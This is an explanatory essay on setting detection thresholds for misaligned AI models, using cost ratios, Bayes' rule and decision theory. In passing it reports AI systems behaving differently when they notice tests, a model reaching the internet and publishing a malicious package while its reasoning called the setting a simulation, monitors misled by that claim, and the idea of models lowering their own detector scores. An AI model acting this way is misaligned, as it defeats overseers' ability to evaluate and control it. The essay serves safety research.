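# Setting detection thresholds for misaligned AI models when a miss is catastrophic and false alarms are costly

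## The decision to deploy and its two possible errors

By the end of training, a developer has spent a lot of money on a model and has some evidence about whether it is *misaligned*, meaning that it would pursue ends the developer did not intend, in ways that could do serious harm. Suppose the developer combines this evidence into a single number, the *detector score*, which is higher for more suspicious models. It can compute the score from the model's internals, its behaviour or both. The developer then has to pick a *threshold*. It flags every model that scores above the threshold, declining to deploy it as it stands, and deploys the rest.

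Some published verdicts use words rather than a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a long set of pre-deployment evaluations and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". A verdict in words still has a threshold, since some amount of bad evidence would have changed "low" to a rating that stopped the release. Stating the threshold as a number makes the consequences of choosing it easier to work out.

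The model is either aligned or misaligned, and the developer either deploys it or flags it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Score at or below the threshold: deploy | Score above the threshold: flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned model** | A useful model goes into service | *False alarm*: the developer retrains or discards a good model |
| **Misaligned model** | *Miss*: a dangerous model goes into service, perhaps as thousands of copies | The developer keeps a dangerous model out of service |

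The *miss rate* is the share of misaligned models that the detector fails to flag, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of aligned models that it flags. Neither rate depends on the *prior*, the probability that a model is misaligned before anyone consults the detector.

Statisticians usually call the two errors type I and type II, but texts differ on which is which. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for sorting cases when one class is much rarer than the other, uses "type I" for overlooking a member of the rare class, which here would be a miss. Many other texts use "type I" for the false alarm. The review also gives a medical example of why the two errors should be treated differently. A sick patient whom the doctor declares healthy may lose the best window for treatment, while a healthy patient declared sick suffers anxiety and extra bills.

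### Why behaviour is not enough

The obvious way to score a model is to watch what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had each model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, gave it safety research to do (in some versions, research aimed at changing the model itself), and looked for sabotage. They found none, but warned that they might have missed a model with a real propensity to sabotage, because it might act only when it was highly confident it would not be caught, or wait for some other trigger.

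More testing of the same kind does not remove this worry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the extreme case, a system that pretends to be helpful during testing and acts against its developer once deployed. If it pretended well enough, its test transcripts would look just like an aligned model's, and no threshold on test behaviour could separate the two.

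It is unclear how close current models come to this, but they do notice tests. When reasoning before answering in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be under test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its statement in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. But the model talked so much about being tested that Apollo did not think the results were much evidence about its alignment either way. METR (2026), another evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model. Its main disagreement was about the "sensitivity" of the alignment assessment, which is the share of real problems that a test catches. METR suspected that the miss rate was higher than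 Anthropic thought.

A model that notices it is being tested may not behave differently, and experiments on this have had conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which steering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites work in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

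Behavioural tests can also fail without any scheming. In an assessment of four security incidents from 2026, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet through a misconfiguration during a hacking exercise that should have had no internet access. The model then published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Throughout the episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read this reasoning in the transcript, but they missed the incident because they treated the model's claim as true. Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond its assigned task, so this is a borderline case of misalignment, but it clearly shows that a detector can fail when the text it relies on is wrong.

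### What a detector of internals reads

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and recomputes them at each layer before it produces the next word. The activations can carry information that never appears in the output. Some detectors try to read that information directly from the activations.

The simplest such detector is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations. A researcher collects activations from responses labelled honest or deceptive, then fits one weight to each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. The weighted sum for a new response is its score. Researchers can train probes on any labels they can collect. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study from August 2026, trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary deployment prompts, and they worked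 better than chance in all six models it covered.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A training penalty keeps the number of entries used at once small. Researchers call these entries *features* and name a feature if the passages that activate it have something in common. A detector score can then include the strength of a named feature. Finding features requires no labelled examples, but people still have to decide which features are suspicious.

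Examining a model's internal features can show what a clean test result depends on. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with names such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown over the course of training. Suppressing them cut the rate at which the model voiced suspicion of a test from 80% to between 0% and 40%. It also raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%, which means the original 0% had depended partly on the model recognising the test.

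A more recent audit, of Claude Mythos 5.2, used the model's internals to produce a score with a cut-off, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for how much awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. About 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or by how much, so readers cannot tell whether the other test results make the model look better than it is.

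*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) holds that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. That may be right in principle, but interpretability tools are young. In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic put most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, which researchers have the most practice in interpreting, and treated readings of the model's internals as weaker evidence. One of Anthropic's tools turns activations into prose, which sometimes contains made-up claims. A detector that reads internals therefore has a miss rate and a false alarm rate, like any other detector.

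### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the two errors. Suppose that 5% of candidate models are misaligned, so the prior is 0.05. The scores of aligned models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of misaligned models follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Nobody knows the real figures, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack even the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector properly.

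The two curves overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. With a threshold of 1, halfway between the two means, an aligned model causes a false alarm if it scores more than one standard deviation above the aligned mean, and a misaligned model is missed if it scores more than one standard deviation below the misaligned mean. This happens to about 16% of aligned models and about 16% of misaligned models.

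If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.17, a misaligned model escapes detection only if it scores more than 1.83 standard deviations below the misaligned average, so the miss rate drops to 3.4%. But 0.17 is barely above the average score of an aligned model, so about 43% of aligned models now set off the alarm. With the same detector, misses fall to roughly a fifth of their previous rate and false alarms nearly triple.

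The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A threshold of 1 gives 16% false alarms and 84% detection, and a threshold of 0.17 gives 43% and 97%. Changing the threshold only moves the developer to a different point on the same curve. Reducing both error rates at once requires a better detector, one that moves the two bell shapes further apart.

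The area under the curve, called the AUROC, is a common summary of the whole curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned model scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.92. The probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reached values above 0.7 on a different task, telling test prompts from deployment prompts. The AUROC does not determine which threshold to use or account for the prior.

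Feng and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold by total errors alone when one class is rare and missing it is the worse error. In the example, deploying every model without checking would be wrong only 5% of the time, whereas a threshold of 1 is wrong 16% of the time. The threshold with the fewest total errors is about 2.47. It is wrong in only 4% of cases, but it lets through about two thirds of the misaligned models. The table gives the results for 1,000 candidate models, of which 50 are misaligned.

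| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Aligned models flagged | Misaligned models flagged | Misaligned models deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 43% | 3.4% | 411 | 48 | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 151 | 42 | 8 |
| 2.47 | 0.7% | 68% | 6 | 16 | 34 |

### Why most flagged models can be aligned

At a threshold of 1 the detector catches 84% of misaligned models and clears 84% of aligned ones. It is easy to slide from there to the belief that a flagged model is 84% likely to be misaligned. Bayes' rule, which combines the prior with the two error rates, gives a very different answer:

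$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.84}{0.05 \times 0.84 + 0.95 \times 0.16} \approx 0.22$$

About 78% of the flagged models are aligned. Aligned candidates outnumber misaligned ones by 19 to 1, so flagging even a modest share of them produces more flags than flagging a large share of the misaligned ones. At the stricter threshold of 0.17, nine in ten flagged models are aligned.

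The chance that a flagged model is misaligned depends heavily on the prior. If 1% of candidates were misaligned, a model flagged at the threshold of 1 would have a 5% chance of being misaligned, and if half of them were, the chance would be 84%. Two people who agree completely about the detector can therefore disagree about how likely a flagged model is to be misaligned.

Real searches for rare misbehaviour have the same problem. Souly and colleagues used a language model to grade their transcripts for sabotage, then read a subset of the flagged ones by hand and found that all of these were false alarms. Anthropic's search for further security incidents began with about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a closer review of those found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

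Flagging models can be useful even when most of the flagged models are aligned. With the threshold at 1, about 1% of the models the developer deploys are misaligned, compared with 5% if it deployed everything. Lowering the threshold to 0.17 reduces this share to 0.3%, but for every 1,000 candidates it flags about 260 more aligned models to stop six more misaligned ones.

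## Choosing the threshold by weighing the costs of the two errors

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.17 in the worked example causes roughly 42 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the *cost ratio*, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Of these two thresholds, 0.17 is better if the ratio is above about 42, and 1 is better if it is below. Comparing all possible thresholds in this way gives the best one.

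### Deriving the rule

Suppose that, after seeing a model's score, the developer puts the probability that it is misaligned at $p$. Deploying it has an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm. Writing $r$ for the cost ratio, flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should flag any model with more than a 5% chance of being misaligned. At a ratio of 100 the threshold falls to about 1%, and at 1,000 to about 0.1%. The developer will therefore often be right to flag a model that is probably aligned. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general and gives the example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

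To turn this into a threshold on the score, the developer needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a score is from a misaligned model than from an aligned one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is misaligned after the score are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If $\pi$ is the prior, the developer should flag a model with score $s$ when

$$\text{likelihood ratio}(s) > \frac{(1-\pi)/\pi}{r}$$

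The numerator is the odds of aligned to misaligned before the test, which are 19 to 1 if the prior probability of misalignment is 5%. A higher prior or a higher cost ratio lowers the threshold for flagging a model. The threshold depends only on the combination of the two, so someone who puts the odds of misalignment ten times lower than a colleague does, but the cost ratio ten times higher, will choose the same threshold.

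*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same rule to calculate how many tests a model must pass before release. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be risky or acceptable. A clean test result then justifies deployment only if a risky model is at least 100 times less likely to produce it than an acceptable one. If a risky model answers 1% of prompts harmfully and an acceptable one half that, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a single harmful answer. If the risky model's rate is 0.01% and the acceptable one's is again half that, the regulator needs 92,097. If the regulator initially thinks the model is 5% likely to be risky, instead of 50%, about 330 clean prompts are enough at the 1% rate.

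The developer can also find the best threshold on the ROC curve. The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, because it measures how much the detection rate rises for a small increase in the false alarm rate. The best threshold is where the slope equals the odds that a model is aligned, divided by the cost ratio. The National Academies' *Appendix D* applies this to screening for a slow-growing cancer, where early detection lengthens survival by 0.5 years and a false positive shortens it by 0.05 years. The cost ratio is 10, so the best slope is a tenth of the odds that a patient is healthy.

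Some common shortcuts for choosing a threshold imply a cost ratio without accounting for how bad a catastrophe would be. One is the Youden index, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes as picking the point on the ROC curve furthest above the diagonal. The slope there is 1, so at a prior of 5% anyone using the index is acting as if the cost ratio were 19. When nobody knows the costs, another shortcut, mentioned by Feng and colleagues, is to set the cost ratio equal to the number of common cases per rare case, which is also 19 at the same prior.

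All of this assumes that higher scores are always more suspicious. If some misaligned models could push their own scores unusually low, a very low score might be a warning too, and a single threshold would no longer be the best rule.

### The example with costs, and with a better detector

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $d$ apart, with the aligned mean at 0, the likelihood ratio of a score $s$ is $e^{ds - d^2/2}$. At a prior of 5%, the best threshold is therefore

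$$s^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln(19/r)}{d}$$

The table compares the original detector, which has $d = 2$, with a better one whose means are 4 apart. Expected cost is per candidate, with one false alarm counted as 1.

| Distance between means | Cost ratio | Best threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.17 | 43% | 3.4% | 0.58 |
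| 2 | 1,000 | −0.98 | 84% | 0.14% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 19 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.58 | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 16% | 0.14% | 0.22 |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the original detector is only slightly better than rejecting every candidate. The best threshold is almost one standard deviation below the mean score of aligned models, so the developer rejects about 84% of aligned models in order to let through only 0.14% of misaligned ones. Rejecting every candidate has an expected cost of 0.95 per candidate, and using the detector at its best threshold reduces this only to 0.87.

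With the better detector, the developer rejects about 16% of aligned models at the same miss rate. Out of 1,000 candidates, it can deploy about 800 aligned models instead of about 155. No threshold on the original detector comes close to this, since the lowest cost that detector can achieve is 0.87.

A badly chosen threshold can still greatly increase the expected cost. If the developer left the original detector at a threshold of 1 when the true cost ratio was 1,000, the expected cost would be about 8.1, nine times the minimum. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) make this point about medicine, where they think people have neglected threshold-setting compared with accuracy.

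Kaur's analysis of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, suggests that a developer should judge a detector by how differently it responds to aligned and misaligned models, rather than by how many misaligned models it catches. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models answered one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and safe models one in 2,000. A campaign that succeeded against 90% of both kinds would provide no evidence. These rates are illustrative.

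### Where the costs enter

A developer could build the cost ratio into the detector's training, by penalising misses more heavily than false alarms, or train the detector normally and apply the ratio afterwards when setting the threshold. Building the ratio into training can make the detector worse. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and on a standard set of everyday images. For pneumonia, they weighted cases of the disease 99 to 1. The network trained without weights and adjusted afterwards did better on that same weighted cost at every stage of training and in every run.

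They attribute this to heavy weights pushing all the predictions towards "pneumonia". Once most predictions are already high, telling a 30% case from a 60% case reduces the training penalty very little, so training does less to sharpen the distinction. They tested only two applications, and neither was misalignment detection. Elkan had recommended the same order of work, but because changing the balance of the training examples had little effect on the standard learning methods of the time.

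Applying the costs afterwards requires probabilities that are accurate for the models the developer will screen. Researchers usually train a detector on a set with many misaligned examples, because there would otherwise be too few to learn from. If half the training examples are misaligned and the detector gives a model a 90% probability of being misaligned, that figure is correct only for a population in which half the models are misaligned. Elkan gives a formula for converting it to a different base rate. If 5% of the screened models are misaligned, the 90% becomes about 32%, and an output of 50% becomes 5%. Elkan also notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too extreme. For these, the developer has to find the cut-off by experiment.

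### What the cost of a miss includes

The cost of a miss is the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a deployed misaligned model causes one. The model might never get an opportunity to do serious harm, or somebody might notice and shut it down first. If the harm is a million times as bad as a false alarm and the chance is one in 1,000, the cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is 1,000.

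This chance depends on how long the model stays in service, because a longer deployment gives a misaligned model more opportunities to cause a catastrophe and so increases the expected harm from a miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals for *safety cases*, structured arguments that the probability of a system causing a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is acceptably low. The developer should estimate the chance specifically for misaligned models that got past the detector, because they may be better than average at avoiding other safeguards. It should not multiply this chance by the probability that the model is misaligned, because the prior already accounts for that.

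The threshold also depends on what the model is allowed to do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who wants treatment advice from an AI that may be aligned or may be trying to do harm. In its model, if only 25% of patients need treatment and the designer gives the AI just enough information to single out 1% of the population, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1% of the population to be treated wrongly. The same restriction limits how much an aligned AI can help. For a developer setting a detection threshold, it therefore lowers both the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, so the developer needs to recalculate their ratio instead of assuming that restrictions always justify a more lenient threshold.

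*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats misalignment as a matter of degree. It shows that handing a particular decision to a significantly misaligned AI can be rational if the AI is accurate enough, or can do enough that the human could not. That is plausible for a narrow task with limited downside. It applies less well when a model could do serious harm across everything it has access to, and that is the case where the threshold is difficult to set.

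Elkan advises measuring the cost of every outcome, including a false alarm, from the same starting point, the situation just before the decision. A widely used set of bank-loan data broke this rule by giving different costs to refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. For an AI developer, the cost of a false alarm therefore excludes money already spent on training, which is gone whatever happens next. It includes the value lost by not deploying a good model or, if the developer tries to replace the model, the price of retraining and the delay.

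### When the score stops mattering

As the harm from a miss grows without limit, the likelihood ratio needed to flag a model falls towards zero, and the developer eventually rejects every model. Fudenberg and Liang reach a similar result in a different way. As the designer in their model puts more weight on the worst case, they rely on the AI for fewer and fewer groups of patients, and eventually give it no information.

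A developer that treated the cost of a miss as infinite could never deploy a model, because no detector reduces the probability of misalignment to exactly zero. It couldn't even deploy a replacement for a model it had rejected. Any developer that deploys models is therefore acting on a finite ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, even if it hasn't written one down.

A weak detector can lead to the same outcome at an ordinary cost ratio. Suppose a detector gives only a pass or a fail and is right 84% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. A misaligned model is then about 5.3 times as likely to fail as an aligned one, and an aligned model is about 5.3 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. With a prior of 5%, the developer should act on the result only if the cost ratio is between about 3.6 and 101. Below that range, it should deploy even models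 that fail, and above it, it should reject even models that pass. The original detector was still of some use at a ratio of 1,000 only because it gives a graded score, and an extremely low score is much stronger evidence than a pass.

A very low prior can make a detector nearly irrelevant. If one model in 100,000 is misaligned and the cost ratio is 1,000, the best threshold for the original detector is about 3.3. The developer then flags about one aligned model in 2,000 and catches only 10% of misaligned ones. This policy is right if the prior is that low, but a small error in the evidence for that prior would matter far more than any adjustment to the threshold.

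### When the cost ratio is uncertain

Few people could defend a precise cost ratio for a catastrophe, and Feng and colleagues note that assigning such costs can be difficult or even immoral. Often, though, the developer only needs to judge whether the true ratio is above or below the *break-even cost ratio*, at which deploying and flagging a particular model would be equally good. From the rule above, the break-even ratio is $(1-p)/p$, the odds that the model is aligned given its score.

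With the original detector and a prior of 5%, the break-even ratio is 19 for a model that scores 1, about 140 for a model that scores 0 (the average for aligned models), and about 380 for a model that scores −0.5. If people agree that a miss is at least 500 times as bad as a false alarm, they should flag all three models, even if they disagree about whether the ratio is 500 or 50,000.

The same method works for choosing between two policies. Swets and colleagues describe a strict and a lenient standard for following up mammograms. The strict standard detects 80% of cancers and sends 20% of healthy women for further examination, while the lenient one detects 95% and sends 50%. If 1% of the women have cancer, moving to the lenient standard finds 15 more cancers per 10,000 women and calls back 2,970 more healthy women. The lenient standard is better if missing a cancer is more than 198 times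 as bad as an unnecessary follow-up.

If the plausible range includes the break-even ratio, the developer should use the mean cost of a miss, not the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the ratio is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 5,000. The mean is 518, so it should flag a model that scores 0, even though it would deploy the same model if it used the most likely ratio. This is uncomfortable because the decision then depends mostly on the possibility that people understand least. But using the most likely ratio would mean ignoring a 10% chance of a very large loss.

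Uncertainty about the ratio also affects how to compare detectors. The AUROC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds no sensible developer would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends scoring classifiers only over the range of thresholds that could plausibly apply. When a miss is catastrophic, this means comparing detectors at very low miss rates, where one with a lower AUROC can be better.

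### Rules that need no prior

The expected-cost rule also requires a prior probability that a model is misaligned, and people disagree about that probability at least as much as they disagree about costs. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for this situation, which Manski (2019) explains alongside an alternative in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Under Wald's *minimax* rule, one finds the worst expected result of each possible policy across all possible states of the world, then chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad.

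The two possible states are that the model is aligned or misaligned. Suppose rejecting a model counts as zero, deploying an aligned model as a gain and deploying a misaligned one as a loss. Any policy that sometimes deploys a misaligned model then has an expected loss in the misaligned state, while rejecting everything never produces a loss. Minimax therefore requires rejecting every model, however good the detector is and whatever the cost ratio. Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this kind of reason. Manski notes that it can lead doctors choosing between treatments to ignore the results of a clinical trial entirely.

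Manski prefers *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a given state is how far its result falls short of the best possible result in that state. For a choice between two actions, regret equals the probability of an error multiplied by the loss the error causes. The developer's regret is therefore the false alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm if the model is aligned, and the miss rate times the loss from a miss if it is misaligned. The developer picks the threshold that minimizes the larger of these two regrets, which is the threshold where they are equal.

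For the original detector at a cost ratio of 100, the minimax regret threshold is about −0.47, which gives a false alarm rate of 68% and a miss rate of 0.68%. The expected-cost rule would give the same threshold with a prior of about 16%, so minimax regret is stricter here than a prior of 5% would justify. Unlike minimax, minimax regret uses the score, and the developer would reject fewer models with a better detector.

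Minimax regret has two drawbacks for this decision. It removes the need to estimate the prior, but the developer still needs a cost ratio, which is also difficult to estimate. It also ignores evidence about the prior, even when that evidence is good. If the developer had strong reasons to think that only one model in 1,000 was misaligned, it would still reject 68% of aligned models under minimax regret, compared with fewer than 2% under the expected-cost rule.

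The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a more theoretical objection in 1954, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose flagging a model leads to a loss of 8 if the model is aligned and no loss if it is misaligned, while deploying it with monitoring leads to no loss if it is aligned and a loss of 10 if it is misaligned. The largest regret is 8 for flagging and 10 for monitored deployment, so a developer who minimizes the largest regret flags the model. Now add unmonitored deployment, which leads to a gain of 4 if the model is aligned and a loss of 20 if it is misaligned. The best result for an aligned model has improved by 4, so the largest regret for flagging rises to 12. The largest regret for monitored deployment is still 10, so the developer switches to monitored deployment, even though they would never pick the new option.

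Chernoff considered this a serious fault. Manski replies that the inconsistency matters only if it makes someone worse off, and points out that minimax regret need not lead to a policy that another policy beats in every state. That is a fair defence of the rule for one decision-maker with a fixed list of options. It is less reassuring when a company draws up its own list, because adding a reckless option could make a risky one look moderate.

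### A precedent in drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice. Approving an ineffective drug that has side effects resembles a miss, and rejecting an effective one resembles a false alarm. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used real estimates of the harm from each error to calculate the figure that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

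In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), the working paper that preceded the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo did the calculation for 25 diseases. They measured the harm of rejecting a drug that works by the severity of the disease, scored between 0 and 1 from deaths and years lived with disability in US health statistics. They measured the harm of approving a drug that does not work by the side effects of medical treatment in general, which scored 0.07 on the same scale. Assuming that half of all candidate drugs work, they then chose the number of patients and the threshold together, because a larger trial gives better evidence but exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may help.

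| Disease | Severity | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs approved | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 98.8% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 98.7% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 98.5% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 98.2% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 98.2% | 2,414 |

The best rate of approving ineffective drugs varies more than twentyfold, while the best rate of approving effective ones hardly changes. The formula for the drug approval threshold has the same form as the one for the AI example. In the drug trials, the average results of effective and ineffective drugs are about 2.8 standard deviations apart for pancreatic cancer and 4.3 for prostate cancer. A regulator can increase this distance by enrolling more patients, but an AI developer has no equally dependable way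 to improve a misalignment detector.

The results are sensitive to the prior. If 60% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the optimal rate of approving ineffective drugs would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Estimates of the prior probability that a model is misaligned differ by much more than ten percentage points, so an AI developer's threshold is likely to be at least as sensitive.

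Montazerhodjat and Lo also start from an existing threshold and work out how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a false alarm, for that threshold to be the right one. A conventional trial with a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of approving an effective drug would be the best design for a disease with a severity of about 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 they studied. An outsider could examine an AI developer's threshold in the same way. With the original detector and a prior of 5%, a developer that deploys every model scoring up to 2 is acting as if a miss were only about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

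In the drug analysis, both errors harm patients, and national statistics put the harms on a common scale. Nobody has comparable data for misaligned models. Patients, drug companies and regulators weigh the errors in drug approval differently, and Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that an advisory board of patient representatives estimate how harmful each error is, while FDA officials keep the final decision. The case for outside estimates is stronger for AI because a developer pays for most of its false alarms itself, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore underestimate the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm.

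## Choosing the threshold by capping the miss rate

A developer who cannot defend a cost ratio can set the highest miss rate it will accept, then pick the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. Doctors often work this way. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) describes how clinicians screening for disease set a minimum accuracy for one group, such as detecting 95% of cancers, and then try to maximize accuracy for the other.

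### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933 the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out the best test under such a limit. Their result, now known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applies directly to the deployment decision. Let $\alpha$ be the cap on the miss rate. Among all rules that respect the cap, the one with the lowest false alarm rate deploys a model with score $s$ when

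$$\text{likelihood ratio}(s) < k$$

and flags it otherwise, where $k$ is the number that makes the miss rate exactly $\alpha$.

Deploying the models in any range of scores adds to the miss rate, because some misaligned models score in that range, but it also puts aligned models into service. With the original detector from the worked example, an aligned model is about 55 times as likely as a misaligned one to score near −1, about 7 times as likely to score near 0, and equally likely to score near 1. The developer therefore deploys the most aligned models without exceeding the cap by starting with the lowest scores and moving up until the miss rate reaches the cap.

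The proof compares this rule with any rival that has the same miss rate. Scores at which both rules deploy add equally to the two miss rates, so each rule must deploy the same share of misaligned models, say $m$, at the scores where it alone deploys. Where only the likelihood-ratio rule deploys, the ratio is below $k$, so that rule deploys a share of the aligned models greater than $m/k$. Where only the rival deploys, the ratio is at least $k$, so the rival deploys a share of the aligned models no greater than $m/k$. The rival therefore deploys fewer aligned models overall, which means it has more false alarms.

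*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2018) gives a version that also covers detectors with only a few possible outputs. These detectors may have no cut-off that gives exactly the allowed miss rate, in which case the best rule decides borderline cases at random. For example, the pass/fail detector that is right 84% of the time passes 16% of misaligned models, so to meet a 1% cap the developer would have to deploy only one in 16 of the models that pass, chosen by lottery. Without a lottery, the developer could deploy nothing, a problem that a graded score avoids.

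The lemma also assumes that the developer knows the likelihood ratio. In practice the developer has only a score, so the lemma supports a single threshold if, as with the expected-cost rule, a higher score is always stronger evidence of misalignment.

### Which error to cap

Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics can show how to control the risks of the two errors, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They compared choosing which error to limit, and how tightly, to an old problem about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals.

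The same detector can be set to cap either misses or false alarms. In *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers*, Simić (2020) used a neural network that classifies small samples of numbers by whether they came from a normal distribution, and set two thresholds, each capping one type of error at 1%. Capping the share of non-normal samples accepted as normal made the network reject about 20% of normal samples, while capping the share of normal samples rejected made it accept about 31% of non-normal ones.

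When a miss is catastrophic, it makes sense to cap the miss rate. Thresholds for most published deception probes are instead set to cap the false alarm rate, which is easier to measure because honest responses are plentiful. With the original detector, a 1% cap on false alarms puts the threshold at 2.33 and misses 63% of misaligned models. If the prior probability that a model is misaligned is 5%, that threshold is right only if a miss is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

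A 1% cap on misses puts the threshold at −0.33. Because the two bell curves have the same shape, the error rates swap, and the developer now misses 1% of misaligned models and rejects 63% of aligned ones.

### The cost ratio implied by a cap

Any cap on misses corresponds to some cost ratio. Under the expected-cost rule with a prior of 5%, the best threshold is where the likelihood ratio equals 19 divided by the cost ratio. The likelihood ratio at a score of −0.33 is about 0.07, so a threshold there is optimal if a miss is about 270 times as bad as a false alarm. The table repeats the calculation for other caps and for the better detector, whose means are 4 apart.

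| Distance between means | Cap on miss rate | Threshold | False alarm rate | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.36 | 36% | 69 |
| 2 | 1% | −0.33 | 63% | 270 |
| 2 | 0.1% | −1.09 | 86% | 1,240 |
| 4 | 5% | 2.36 | 0.9% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 70 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 18% | 1,490 |

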